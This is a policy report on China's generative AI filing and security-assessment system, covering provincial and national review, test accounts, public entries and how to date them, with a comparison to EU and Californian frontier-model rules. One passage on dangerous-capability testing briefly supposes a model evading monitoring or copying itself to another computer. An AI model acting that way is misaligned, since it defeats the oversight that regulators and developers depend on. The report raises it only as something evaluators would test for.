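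Passing the assessment implies a low minimum level of ability. A model that passes can respond to ordinary questions about Chinese history and culture, and it usually refuses the questions it is supposed to refuse. Many small models could probably do this after some fine-tuning.

China has standards for measuring what models can do. The Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), which took effect in February 2025, sets out metrics for how well a large model understands and generates content. The 智情日参 guide also lists an industry standard on evaluating the capability of large pre-trained models, in force since December 2025, but doesn't include results under either standard among the filing materials. The CAC could presumably ask every applicant for comparable scores, so their absence looks like a choice about what the filing is for.

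### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities examine what a model can do if it doesn't refuse, whereas content tests check whether it refuses a question or answers it harmlessly. For weapons, testers could check whether the model can guide a non-expert through steps that normally need a specialist. For cyberattacks, they could give the model real software and see whether it can break in. For loss of control, they could put the model in a simulated workplace and watch whether it evades monitoring or tries to copy itself to another computer.

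GB/T 45654-2025 contains none of these tests. Some of the questions that a model should refuse might well be about bombs, because the first group of risks includes promoting terrorism and violence. But a refusal shows only that the model turned down that question in that wording. A user who rewords the question, or removes the safety training from a downloadable model, may still get the information.

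The standard requires companies to protect their models against malicious inputs, data theft and backdoors, but it doesn't require them to find out whether a model could help someone attack other systems.

Officials could in theory run such tests themselves through the test accounts. The people Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 didn't know exactly what the official tests contained, but they all expected them to be mainly about content security.

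Chinese policy documents do discuss these dangers outside the filing system. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework covers nearly thirty risks, including help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI. The framework recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and building in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also calls for an AI safety assessment system.

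The framework isn't binding, so it doesn't require companies to test for dangerous capabilities. Its specific recommendations on weapons and control are also more about building and running a model than testing one. For open-weight models, it recommends only stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from base models to the products built on them, a recommendation Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

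There are still reasons to take the framework seriously. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first version came out in 2024. Some of the planned standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the new focus on keeping AI under human control was a "major leap".

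The framework's risk grading may matter most for capability disclosure. It grades an AI system by its level of intelligence and by the nature and scale of its use. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. If regulators adopted that standard and made it part of the filing, companies would have to tell the state something about how capable their models were, which the current assessment doesn't require. The standard was still being drafted in October 2025, and grading a model's intelligence wouldn't necessarily involve testing whether it could help to build a weapon.

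Sheehan and Singer also give reasons for doubt. They expect control of political content to remain the priority, and they think China's system for evaluating the most serious AI risks lags behind that of the United States. What happened to the clause in TC260-003 is another reason for doubt. The drafters may have decided that such concerns fit better in the framework, but putting them there moved them further from anything a company has to do before launch.

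Few other documents seem likely to fill the gap soon. The 智情日参 guide, from January 2026, lists 17 national and industry standards on AI, and none has weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control in its title. China's general AI law is still only a plan. It could let the CAC or another agency demand dangerous-capability tests, but until a law or binding standard does so, a company can complete its security assessment without running one.

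## Passing provincial and national review

A company that wants a service filing must pass two reviews by the same regulator. Its provincial internet office checks the confidential file and tests the model, and then the national CAC does both again. The Interim Measures don't describe these steps. The 智情日参 guide gives the fullest account, and Guangzhou's official guide gives a shorter one with the same outline.

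### From first contact to filing number

The review begins before the company has an application form. The company contacts its provincial office and describes the model, and the office replies with a list of required documents. The office may also assign someone to help with the form. According to the 智情日参 guide, either side can start the process. In 2024 Bit Wise heard conflicting accounts of who starts it, including one in which the process always began with a request from the CAC after the algorithm filing.

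The company then submits its file with working test accounts. As of January 2026, this usually meant taking the provincial office bound paper copies stamped with the company's seal, along with an identical electronic version.

The provincial office checks that the documents are complete and that the service complies with the rules, and it runs its own technical test. If it finds a problem, it tells the company what to change, and the company resubmits. If it is satisfied, it refers the case to the national CAC.

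The national CAC has experts examine the documents and the model more closely. It also runs a second technical test and consults other ministries, including those responsible for industry and the police. In 2023 the Han Kun lawyers 解 and 赵 warned that a provider might face three separate security assessments, one from the CAC and one from each of these two ministries. A single review in which the CAC consults both ministries is presumably easier for companies, though some provincial offices still ask for proof of a separate cybersecurity filing.

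If the service passes, the CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to its public list. If it doesn't, the company has to repeat the launch filing, according to Guangzhou's guide. Failing at the provincial stage seems to be a smaller setback, because the company can revise its submission and return to the same office.

Service registration has no second review. The provincial office still checks the documents and runs a safety test before issuing a launch number, and it reports the result to the national CAC.

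### Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong

Provincial offices differ mainly in how much they do before the formal submission. The table follows the procedures in the 智情日参 guide.

| | Beijing | Shanghai | Guangdong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | The company emails an information form and a description of the model, then waits in a queue | The company contacts the office and can send its technical plan for review | The company first works out whether it needs filing or registration |
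| On-site pre-test | Yes, if the office decides that the service needs a filing | None listed | Yes, with two or three product, compliance and algorithm staff |
| When the company gets the application form | After passing the pre-test | At first contact | After passing the pre-test |
| Testing after submission | The company may have to retest the model if the office finds problems with it | Online or in person, once the documents are complete | Online or in person, once the documents are complete |

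A company in Beijing or Guangdong can therefore fail before it has formally applied. Even if the CAC published every application it received, the record would omit those companies. Zhejiang has a different informal stage, in which companies send in draft documents and test accounts and revise them in response to comments before submitting the sealed version.

In Shanghai and Guangdong, the test after submission is supposed to verify "performance and safety" (性能与安全性). The guide doesn't define performance. On the application form, applicants report the refusal rate under model performance, so officials may well mean the refusal rate here too, rather than capability.

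Some of Bit Wise's sources thought that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought the offices only forwarded documents to Beijing. By 2026 the guide's general procedure included a provincial test, so practice seems to have become more uniform, at least in the written procedure.

### What officials can see through the test accounts

A public chatbot is usually a model with filters around it. One may check the user's question before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. An official with both kinds of test account can tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, which an ordinary user can't easily do.

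Suppose officials put the same 200 sensitive questions to a chatbot through both accounts and get 196 acceptable answers with the filters on and 182 with them off. The model alone answers 91% of the questions acceptably, and the filters add 7 percentage points. If only 120 answers had been acceptable with the filters off, the officials would know that the company had put a weakly trained model behind a strong filter, while members of the public would still see 98% acceptable answers.

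The unfiltered account can also reveal knowledge that the public product hides. If a filter blocks every question about explosives, users can't assess the model's knowledge of the chemistry involved, but an official can see how well it answers unless the model itself refuses.

Officials can test models on more than sensitive questions. Under Guangzhou's guide, applicants provide details of their model's API, which testers could use to send thousands of questions automatically. Since every service filing goes through the national CAC, the agency could give every applicant's model the same test and rank the models before launch.

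Outsiders can do none of this with a published entry, because it contains no answers from the model. The state loses some of its advantage when the service launches, since anyone who can open an account can then test the filtered version. If the company releases the model's weights, outsiders can also study the model without the company's filters. The state keeps its advantage longer with closed models, but it sees both kinds earlier than outsiders do.

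There is no public evidence that the CAC has compiled such a ranking. Officials probably concentrate on content. Some of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed also said the CAC had outsourced the tests to third-party agencies. If so, contractors may hold much of the detailed knowledge. Officials have not always understood the technology well, either. Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment study cites a Wall Street Journal report on a meeting where ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. Sheehan adds, however, that the regulators have since evolved.

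Officials also can't use a test account to retrain a model or examine its weights, so the model could have abilities that the test questions don't bring out. The accounts give the state a good opportunity to learn about capability if it chooses to use them for that.

### Failing without a refusal

The CAC reports only successful applications. Its notice for September and October 2026 gives the number of new filings and registrations, but not how many companies applied, withdrew or had to try again.

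The CAC may issue few formal refusals that it could publish. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. A company can go through several rounds of fine-tuning before the CAC is satisfied, and some may remain in this cycle for a long time. Guangzhou's guide tells companies that don't pass the provincial review to revise their documents or adjust "the model's capabilities" (模型能力), depending on the feedback.

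An outside reader therefore can't calculate a pass rate. The 133 services that completed a filing in September and October could have been almost all of the applicants or a small fraction of them. The reader also can't see why a filing was delayed. A company with incomplete data-labelling rules, a company whose chatbot kept endorsing separatism, and a company that never applied would all be missing from the list.

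Repeated rounds of review can make a good developer look slow. Suppose two companies finish equally capable models in March. One passes review at the first attempt, while the other needs three rounds because its model answers political questions too freely. The second company appears on the list months later, and a reader might wrongly conclude that its engineers were behind.

### ERNIE Bot and the first approvals

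Baidu unveiled its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023. Engadget's *Baidu opens up its ERNIE generative AI to the public* describes a demonstration in which the chatbot summarised a science-fiction novel and suggested ways to continue the story. Baidu didn't open it to the general public until 31 August, after receiving approval.

Baidu, Alibaba and their rivals had also launched dozens of models but held back public chatbots while they waited for approval, according to a Reuters story in Free Malaysia Today, *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023). Meanwhile, Baidu built ERNIE into its search engine and other products, so the technology was in use before the chatbot was approved.

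Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* counted 11 models in the first batch, including one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one from ByteDance. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that it was unclear who else would get approval and that the CAC didn't respond to a faxed request for comment. Fortune (2023) reported that ERNIE Bot passed one million users on its first day.

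ERNIE Bot was approved more than five months after Baidu unveiled it, so the approval date is a poor guide to when Baidu had a working chatbot. Baidu also kept improving the model during those months. In August it said that ERNIE Bot was faster and could analyse data and handle image inputs, and that training throughput had tripled since March.

The five months between ERNIE Bot's unveiling and its public launch are a poor measure of how long the review took. When Baidu unveiled the model, the CAC hadn't yet published a draft of the Interim Measures, and the final version took effect only 16 days before the launch. Sheehan describes the early process as an informal back-and-forth between companies and regulators over whether a model was safe enough to release. Some of this probably happened before the Measures took effect, since officials are unlikely to have done all the work on 11 models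 in 16 days.

### Registration or licence?

If the service filing is a licence, the state can keep a model offline, whereas a registration only gives the state a record of models. Bit Wise points out that licensing would be a stronger tool for social control today and might later help the government deal with dangerous frontier models.

Bit Wise quotes two scholars who disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many AI companies were "now merely required to register their security assessment filings" with local CAC offices and no longer needed a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators had in practice treated registration "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied a model was safe.

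They disagree less about the first approvals than these quotations suggest. Zhang also describes the August 2023 approvals as licences and, based on what lawyers had observed, dates the relaxation to late 2023. They disagree mainly about what happened after that.

The interviews in Bit Wise took place between April and June 2024, so they are a reasonable test of Zhang's claim that companies have only needed to register since late 2023. Lawyers who guided companies through the process described the older algorithm filing as quick and light, and many products needed only that filing. But for public generative AI products, they described repeated testing before launch. Bit Wise concluded that regulators could keep these products offline if they weren't satisfied.

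This supports Sheehan's reading of the service filing, but Bit Wise spoke to only a few lawyers, and their accounts sometimes conflicted. Sheehan also gave feedback on a draft of the article, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

Zhang's lawyers may have been describing service registration, a different procedure for companies that call a filed model. These companies deal mainly with their local office, which closely resembles Zhang's description. But Zhang also mentions security assessments, and service registration doesn't require an assessment report. Local practice may also have varied more in 2023 than it does now.

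The legal text doesn't settle whether the procedure is a filing or a licence. The National (2023) reported that the Interim Measures required developers to obtain "relevant administrative licences" but gave no further detail. That clause applies only where another law or regulation already requires a licence, and Article 17 itself uses the word for filing. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, an agency that rejects a licence application must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. Ministries also can't create new licences through departmental rules such as the Interim Measures. By calling the procedure a filing, the CAC can ask for another round of changes without issuing a formal refusal.

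Practice in 2025 and 2026 mostly fits Sheehan's reading. The 智情日参 guide treats assessment and filing as conditions for launch. Shanghai penalised three websites that had restored their generative features without passing a security assessment, which would make little sense if companies could launch first and register later.

Apple's experience also looks more like licensing, because Apple apparently had to return to the regulator to offer a filed service on more kinds of device. The CAC announced the filing of Apple Intelligence for phones in July 2026. By 9 November Apple had completed the procedure for tablets and laptops too, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

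Some of the evidence favours Zhang. When Jiangsu found 92 unfiled websites and apps in 2025, it gave them a deadline to file, whereas a strict licensing authority would probably have shut them down first. More services are also taking the lighter route of registration, which made up about 63% of new entries in September and October 2026. But a provincial office tests even these services before it issues a launch number, so "merely registering" understates what companies have to do.

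The service filing is best understood as a licence in practice, though not in law, and service registration as a lighter local version of it. The algorithm filing is much closer to an ordinary registration. A service filing therefore shows official permission as well as the company's own claim to have a product, but not that officials thought the product was especially good.

### Attempts to simplify the review

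The CAC has tried to make filing easier while keeping the tests. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to reduce compliance costs and "optimize the filing process for large models", in Bit Wise's translation. One lawyer had said the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering a full review only for high-risk models.

The procedures in the 智情日参 guide do not divide services by risk. Whether a company files or registers depends on what it has done to the model, so a harmless recipe generator with its own fine-tuned model still gets the full review.

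At a press conference in February 2026, Beijing reported that one-on-one guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city also said the guidance had helped 54 models complete a filing and 43 products complete a registration. The brief report doesn't give enough detail to tell whether approval is faster because scrutiny is lighter or because companies submit better documents and need fewer rounds of revision.

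The national total has also grown faster. Zhuang gave a figure of 663 completed service filings on 1 December 2025, according to the 智情日参 guide. The CAC's total of 1,245 on 31 October 2026 implies another 582 in eleven months, almost as many as in the first 27 months after ERNIE Bot's approval. The CAC must have become better at handling many cases, whether through experience, more testers or less demanding reviews.

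The single online system that opened in November 2026 may save companies some paperwork. In its notice, the CAC says the system is meant to standardise filing and make it more convenient, but mentions no change to the provincial review, the consultation of other ministries or the second round of testing.

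## Reading and dating a public entry

The CAC gives each filed service one row in a table and each filed algorithm about one page. Each entry identifies a product and the company responsible for it. A careful reader can also estimate when the product was ready, but the entries contain almost nothing about how good it is.

### The row for a filed service

Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI features for its own devices, is a good example because the press covered its filing closely. The CAC published the entry on 15 July 2026 in *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a special notice on seven phone services. 新浪网's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026) gives the company and the filing number, and 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案* (2026) gives the device. *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (Zheng 2026), on the state news site China.org.cn, gives the date.

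| Field | Apple's entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Apple智能 | The name the company filed under, which can be a model, a product or a brand |
| Company | 苹果技术开发（上海）有限公司, Apple's subsidiary in Shanghai | The legal entity responsible for the service |
| Filing number | Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 | The place of filing, the name in Latin letters and a string of digits |
| Filing date | 8 July 2026 | The day the filing was complete |
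| Device | Apple phones | The hardware that the filing covers, a detail specific to on-device services |

Companies name their services in very different ways. 新浪网's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026) gives all seven names on the July list. Vivo called its service an on-device large model, Samsung used the Chinese brand name for Galaxy AI, and Nubia included the word Doubao, the name of ByteDance's chatbot. Nubia's choice is a strong hint about whose technology it uses, but Samsung's gives no such hint. None of the seven names includes a version number.

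The company named in an entry is often a local subsidiary, so finding everything a foreign or diversified group has filed requires its subsidiaries' Chinese names. The listed location shows which provincial office handled the filing, but it is weak evidence of where the engineers work because local subsidies can influence where companies file. Shanghai's Xuhui district, for example, raised its reward for filing from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, according to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, a study of more than 6,000 filing records up to November 2025.

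The digits in Apple's number look like a date, 16 June 2025, followed by a serial number. That date is almost 13 months before the filing date and could be the day an office opened Apple's case, but none of the reports that print the number explains it.

### Registrations and the notice inside the product

The row for a service registration is similar, but it lists an application or function instead of a model and a launch number instead of a filing number. If the recipe app from the earlier example registered in Guangdong, its row would list the app, the company and the province.

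A product should show whose model it uses, because the provider has to display the model's name and number. In its notice for September and October 2026, the CAC tells providers to put them in a prominent place or on the product's details page. A reader who starts from an app can therefore find the model's name and look up its entry. Finding every app that uses a given model is harder, because the reader would have to check apps one by one.

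Officials differ in how firmly they word this duty. The CAC uses "should" (应), as does Beijing's office in announcements such as the one in 北京日报's *北京市新增22款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Guangzhou's guide uses "may" (可) for service filings and registrations. It is stricter about deep-synthesis algorithms, because the 2022 provisions require companies to display the filing number and link to the public information about the algorithm.

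Apps must display the model's name but don't have to display its version, so an app could move to a much stronger version of the same model without changing its notice.

### The page for an algorithm

An entry in the algorithm registry includes a short public statement by the company. Under Guangzhou's guide, the statement should cover the algorithm's basic principle, how it operates, where the company uses it and what it is for.

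In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) examined the first 30 entries, which the CAC released in August 2022, and found almost no meaningful detail in the descriptions. For example, Weibo, a social media platform, said that its algorithm for ranking trending searches adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and dissemination, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could more or less have guessed this formula. The description doesn't explain how Weibo measures any of these numbers, so a competitor couldn't use it to reproduce the list.

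The company also picks an algorithm type. The law firm Han Kun (2023) lists five: generation and synthesis, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search and filtering, and dispatch and decision-making. The filing system merged deep synthesis into the first type, so a face-swapping tool and a frontier language model would have the same type, and a reader would have to tell them apart by the name and the statement.

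Entries for synthetic media can still be useful because they are narrower than service filings. A company may have one service filing for its main model and several algorithm filings for text, images, video and speech. Qian uses these records to study which functions the leading developers are building, and found, for example, that all four big technology companies she examined offered virtual humans. The records are evidence of the range of a company's products, but they don't show whether its virtual humans are convincing.

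### What the public doesn't get

Sheehan and Du also read the registry's user manual, which the CAC had written for companies, and compared its screenshots with the public pages. One screenshot showed a form asking for the name and source of every open-source and self-built dataset used to train the algorithm. The form also asked whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. On another page, companies had to upload a security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual mentioned sections on the algorithm's strategy and risks but didn't show what companies had to write there. The public entries included none of this material.

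Sheehan and Du also found from the manual that the CAC didn't appear to get direct access to companies' algorithms or code, although some observers had thought it would.

The split between public and confidential material hasn't changed much since then. Guangzhou's guide lists four main documents for an algorithm filing, and only one is for publication. The other three are a letter of commitment, a description of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, and the self-assessment report. Public entries for service filings contain even less. The entries for the seven phone services in July 2026 had no statement of principle or purpose.

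The table compares what the regulator probably knows about a filed service with what the public can see.

| Information | In the confidential file | In the public entry |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | The company's full report | No |
| Training data | Sources, types and volumes | No |
| Test results | Refusal rates and the share of acceptable answers | No |
| Model size | Possibly, since Guangdong considers it when sorting applicants | No |
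| Computing power | Resources for running the model, but no known field for training | No |

The last two rows show why the word "withheld" needs care. The CAC has companies' security assessments and chooses not to publish them, but it may never have asked most companies how much computing power they used in training. If it published every application form, readers would learn a lot about data sources but still might not be able to estimate the computing power used.

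Many Western developers publish model cards, which are short documents about a model's uses and limits. Sheehan and Du note that these usually include basic performance measures, whereas the Chinese registry focuses on security and gives the government and the public different information. A public entry has no equivalent of a benchmark table.

The new online system doesn't seem to fix this, because its search options only help readers find an entry they already know something about.

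### From finished model to national notice

A service filing goes through five steps that matter for dating a model:

1. The company finishes a version that it is willing to submit.
2. It submits the confidential file to the provincial office.
3. The national CAC completes the filing.
4. The provincial office announces it.
5. The CAC includes it in a national notice, which usually covers two months.

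The public normally gets dates only for the last three. Qian estimates that the review takes two to five months for a model and two to three months for a deployment, her term for a service that uses an existing model unchanged. Cases vary a lot, and she estimates that the dates in the records are typically about three months late. Beijing says it cut its average from four months to two, which is consistent with her range.

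A second delay follows approval, and it is easier to measure because the CAC dates its notices. The dates below come from the CAC, 第一财经, 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and three entries that Digital Policy Alert published in 2025 under the same title. The last two columns show how long the public waited to learn of a service filed on the last or first day of the period.

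| Period | National notice | Wait if filed on the last day | Wait if filed on the first day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 11 days | 101 days | Digital Policy Alert |
| July–August 2025 | 10 September 2025 | 10 days | 71 days | Digital Policy Alert |
| September–October 2025 | 11 November 2025 | 11 days | 71 days | Digital Policy Alert |
| January–February 2026 | 17 March 2026 | 17 days | 75 days | Digital Policy Alert |
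| May–June 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 10 days | 70 days | 钛媒体 |
| July–August 2026 | 14 September 2026 | 14 days | 75 days | 第一财经 |
| September–October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 20 days | 80 days | CAC |

For a model in a two-month notice, the two delays add up to anywhere from two months and ten days to about seven and a half months. Most of the uncertainty comes from the review.

Provincial announcements can list filings weeks before the national notice does. Beijing's office announced its September additions on the 24th and six more filings on 28 October, according to 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The national notice covering those six came out 23 days later. Comparing successive provincial lists also narrows down the filing date, since Beijing's six must have been added in the 34 days between the two announcements.

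The CAC sometimes departs from its schedule. It published the seven phone services a week after they were filed, then included them again in September among the 124 new filings for July and August, so adding the two notices together would count those services twice. Reposts can also mislead readers about dates. 网信上海's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年7月至8月）* (2026) is a copy of the national notice, dated a day after the original.

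### Working back to a completion date

A reader can estimate when a company finished a model by subtracting the review time from the filing date. For an entry dated 15 October 2026, a review of two to five months puts the submission between 15 May and 15 August. Qian notes that a model has to be fully developed before a company can submit it, so the company probably had a working model by 15 August at the latest.

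The main training run would have ended earlier still. The 智情日参 guide allows two months after training for adding filters and fine-tuning. Subtracting these two months as well gives a range from 15 March to 15 June. This step is less reliable because the guide describes a typical schedule, and large laboratories may work much faster.

A reader who knows only that the service was in the notice for September and October has to use the whole period. The earliest likely submission date is then 1 April (five months before 1 September) and the latest is 31 August (two months before 31 October), which widens the range from three months to five.

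The late end of these ranges is more reliable than the early end. A company must have a model before submitting it, but may have had it for a year before deciding to launch in China. The version that passes may also be newer than the one first submitted, because companies often fine-tune during the review. The estimate is most useful for showing that the company had a model good enough to submit by a certain date.

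ERNIE Bot offers a rough check on the estimate that training ends four to seven months before public release. Baidu opened the chatbot to the public on 31 August 2023, which would put the end of training between 31 January and 30 April. Baidu demonstrated it in March, within that range. The match may be partly luck, since the review process was still informal in 2023.

The phone list shows how the method can fail. All seven services have the same filing date, 8 July 2026, although the seven companies surely didn't finish their models together. According to 新浪网, the services from Huawei, Vivo and Oppo had already rolled out. For these companies, the date probably shows when the CAC was ready to clear a new category, and a reader who counted back from it would date their work too late. When several entries in the same category share a date, it's best to look for other evidence, such as a product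 announcement or a public test version.

Subtracting two to three months from an app's registration date gives an estimate of when the app was ready for submission. An app registered on 15 October was probably ready between 15 July and 15 August, but the model behind it could be much older. A wave of registrations is therefore better evidence of when companies decided to use a model than of when its developer finished it.

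### New versions leave little trace

An entry's date is, at best, the date of the first version the company filed. Qian found that both the service filings and the deep-synthesis filings track families of models, so a later version normally stays under the original entry. She lists ten versions that three leading developers worked on in 2025, including DeepSeek's R1, and notes that just three entries cover all ten.

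New filings from leading developers slowed in 2025. Qian thinks these developers were concentrating on improving the models they had already filed. The records can't show that work, so the most active developers look idle, and a reader could take the slowdown to mean that they had less to release.

Article 24 of the 2022 provisions requires companies to report changes to their filing information within ten working days. Han Kun explains that firms that supply deep-synthesis technology have the same duty.

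It's less clear when a new version counts as a change. On a strict reading, it often would, because the algorithm form that Sheehan and Du described asked for the names of the training datasets, and training a new version on new data would make the old form inaccurate. Practice seems looser. Qian writes that algorithm filings were supposed to track model updates, but that only a few developers refiled, between 2022 and 2023. The companion rules are more explicit and require a new assessment after a major change caused by new technology.

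In its notice for September and October 2026, the CAC reports that the filing information of one generative AI service had changed. The CAC had 1,112 filed services on its list at the end of August. If each had made only one reportable change a year, there would have been about 185 changes in two months. The notice for May and June, which 钛媒体 reproduces, mentions no changes.

Such a low number has at least three possible explanations. The CAC may not treat a new version as a change to the filing, companies may be ignoring the duty, or companies may report new versions but the CAC announces only the changes that affect a public field. In the third case, the regulator would have a fairly good record of updates while the public had almost none. The public lists don't contain enough information to choose between these explanations.

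### Apple Intelligence, date by date

Apple unveiled Apple Intelligence in June 2024. It had a version running in China by 31 March 2026, 99 days before the filing date, because some devices there briefly received the features before Apple withdrew them, according to 新浪网. Apple may have changed the underlying model between then and the filing.

On 15 July the public learned that Apple had a filing for phones, which company held it, and when the filing was complete. 网易数码's *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026) pointed out that the launch date, the first features, and the supported devices and system versions were still unknown. The same day, an Alibaba spokesperson told reporters that Alibaba's Qwen model would be part of Apple Intelligence on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and headsets in China.

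The type of procedure also suggested that Apple had trained or adapted a model of its own. Qwen was already available as a filed model, so Apple would normally have needed only a registration, rather than a service filing, to call it. According to 凤凰网, Reuters reported in August, citing people familiar with the matter, that Apple had trained a large language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. That report, if accurate, confirms the inference, but a reader in July couldn't have been sure of it, since Apple might have needed a filing simply because it was running a model on the device.

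Press coverage of the approval continued for months. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) appeared on 15 October, 99 days after the CAC's notice, so its headline could mislead a reader about when the approval happened.

The public learned what the service could do when Apple opened some features to developers on 4 November, in a test version of iOS 27.3. They included live translation, writing tools, photo clean-up and custom emoji, according to 凤凰网's *Apple智能完成平板和笔记本场景备案* (2026). Users could pass some requests to Qwen through Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and ask questions about photos, PDFs and presentations. 快科技's *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026) adds that the full conversational version of Siri was still missing. Developers with a compatible phone could learn more about the product's abilities from the test version than from the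 filing, which had been public for four months.

On 9 November the Shanghai office announced that Apple had completed the filing for tablets and laptops as well. The office didn't mention headsets, even though Alibaba had included them in its plans. Apple planned to release the phone features to the general public in December.

This extension is visible in the public record because phone entries include a field for the device. If Apple had instead replaced the model on the same phones with one twice as capable, every public field could have stayed the same.

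Apple's may be the one changed filing in the CAC's notice for September and October, but the notice doesn't name the service. Adding two kinds of device looks much more like a change to an existing filing than a new service, and the CAC published the notice only 11 days after the Shanghai announcement. But the filing may fall outside the notice's period, which ended on 31 October. The Shanghai announcement, as reported in 第一财经's *“Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景* (2026), says the filing was complete but gives no completion date.

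If the changed entry is Apple's, the CAC must have finished the work in October and the Shanghai office must have waited at least nine days to announce it. That's possible, since the phone list took seven days. The simpler reading is that Apple completed the change in November and the changed entry is another company's. The notice for November and December should help settle this. If it lists another changed filing, Apple would be a strong candidate for that one.

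## Comparing the regime with frontier laws in the EU and the United States

China's filing rules apply when a company offers a service to the public. Frontier laws apply mostly based on how much computing power a company used to train its model, and they cover different dangers. A large developer in California has to report on risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the state doesn't test how the developer's chatbot answers political questions.

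CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models, centred on safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will look for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. A Chinese service filing doesn't include a safety framework.

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's law takes effect in stages from the same day.

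### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. The basic duties also cover developers well below the frontier, although Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes the duties as falling on frontier developers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that generates language, images or video generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications).

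Another threshold, a hundred times higher, matters more for capability disclosure. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission can hear about a model before training ends.

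The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, and an estimate of training compute is enough for that. The provider has to explain more if it wants to argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The public doesn't receive the notice. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline for adding a model.

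The technical documentation required by Article 53 is much more detailed. Annex XI says that it must cover:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters,
- the sources and preparation of the training data,
- the computing power, time and energy used in training,
- for a model with systemic risk, evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

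An official could judge a model's size and capability far better from this document than from a Chinese application form, which has no known field for training compute. But the provider keeps the document and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, only on request, so the office may not have a copy.

The provider must publish a summary of the training content by the time it puts the model on the EU market. In the Commission's template, the provider lists the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, and gives a rough size for each type of data. For text, it chooses one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Models trained on 2 trillion and 9 trillion tokens would fall in the same band. The summary helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their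 work, but it contains no test results.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds the disclosure closest to a full account of capability. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter writes a report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model's capabilities and tendencies, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and documents the tests behind that decision. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check the company's interpretation of its scores. The tests must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

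The AI Office should have the model report by the time the model goes on the market. The Code lets a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. The company has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code is voluntary. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but no major Chinese developer. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but it can show compliance in other ways, so the AI Office may not receive a report from it in the same form.

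### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to its opening findings, the state needs a law that follows the most advanced AI research and warns officials and the public about serious dangers. The CAC's lists have never had that purpose.

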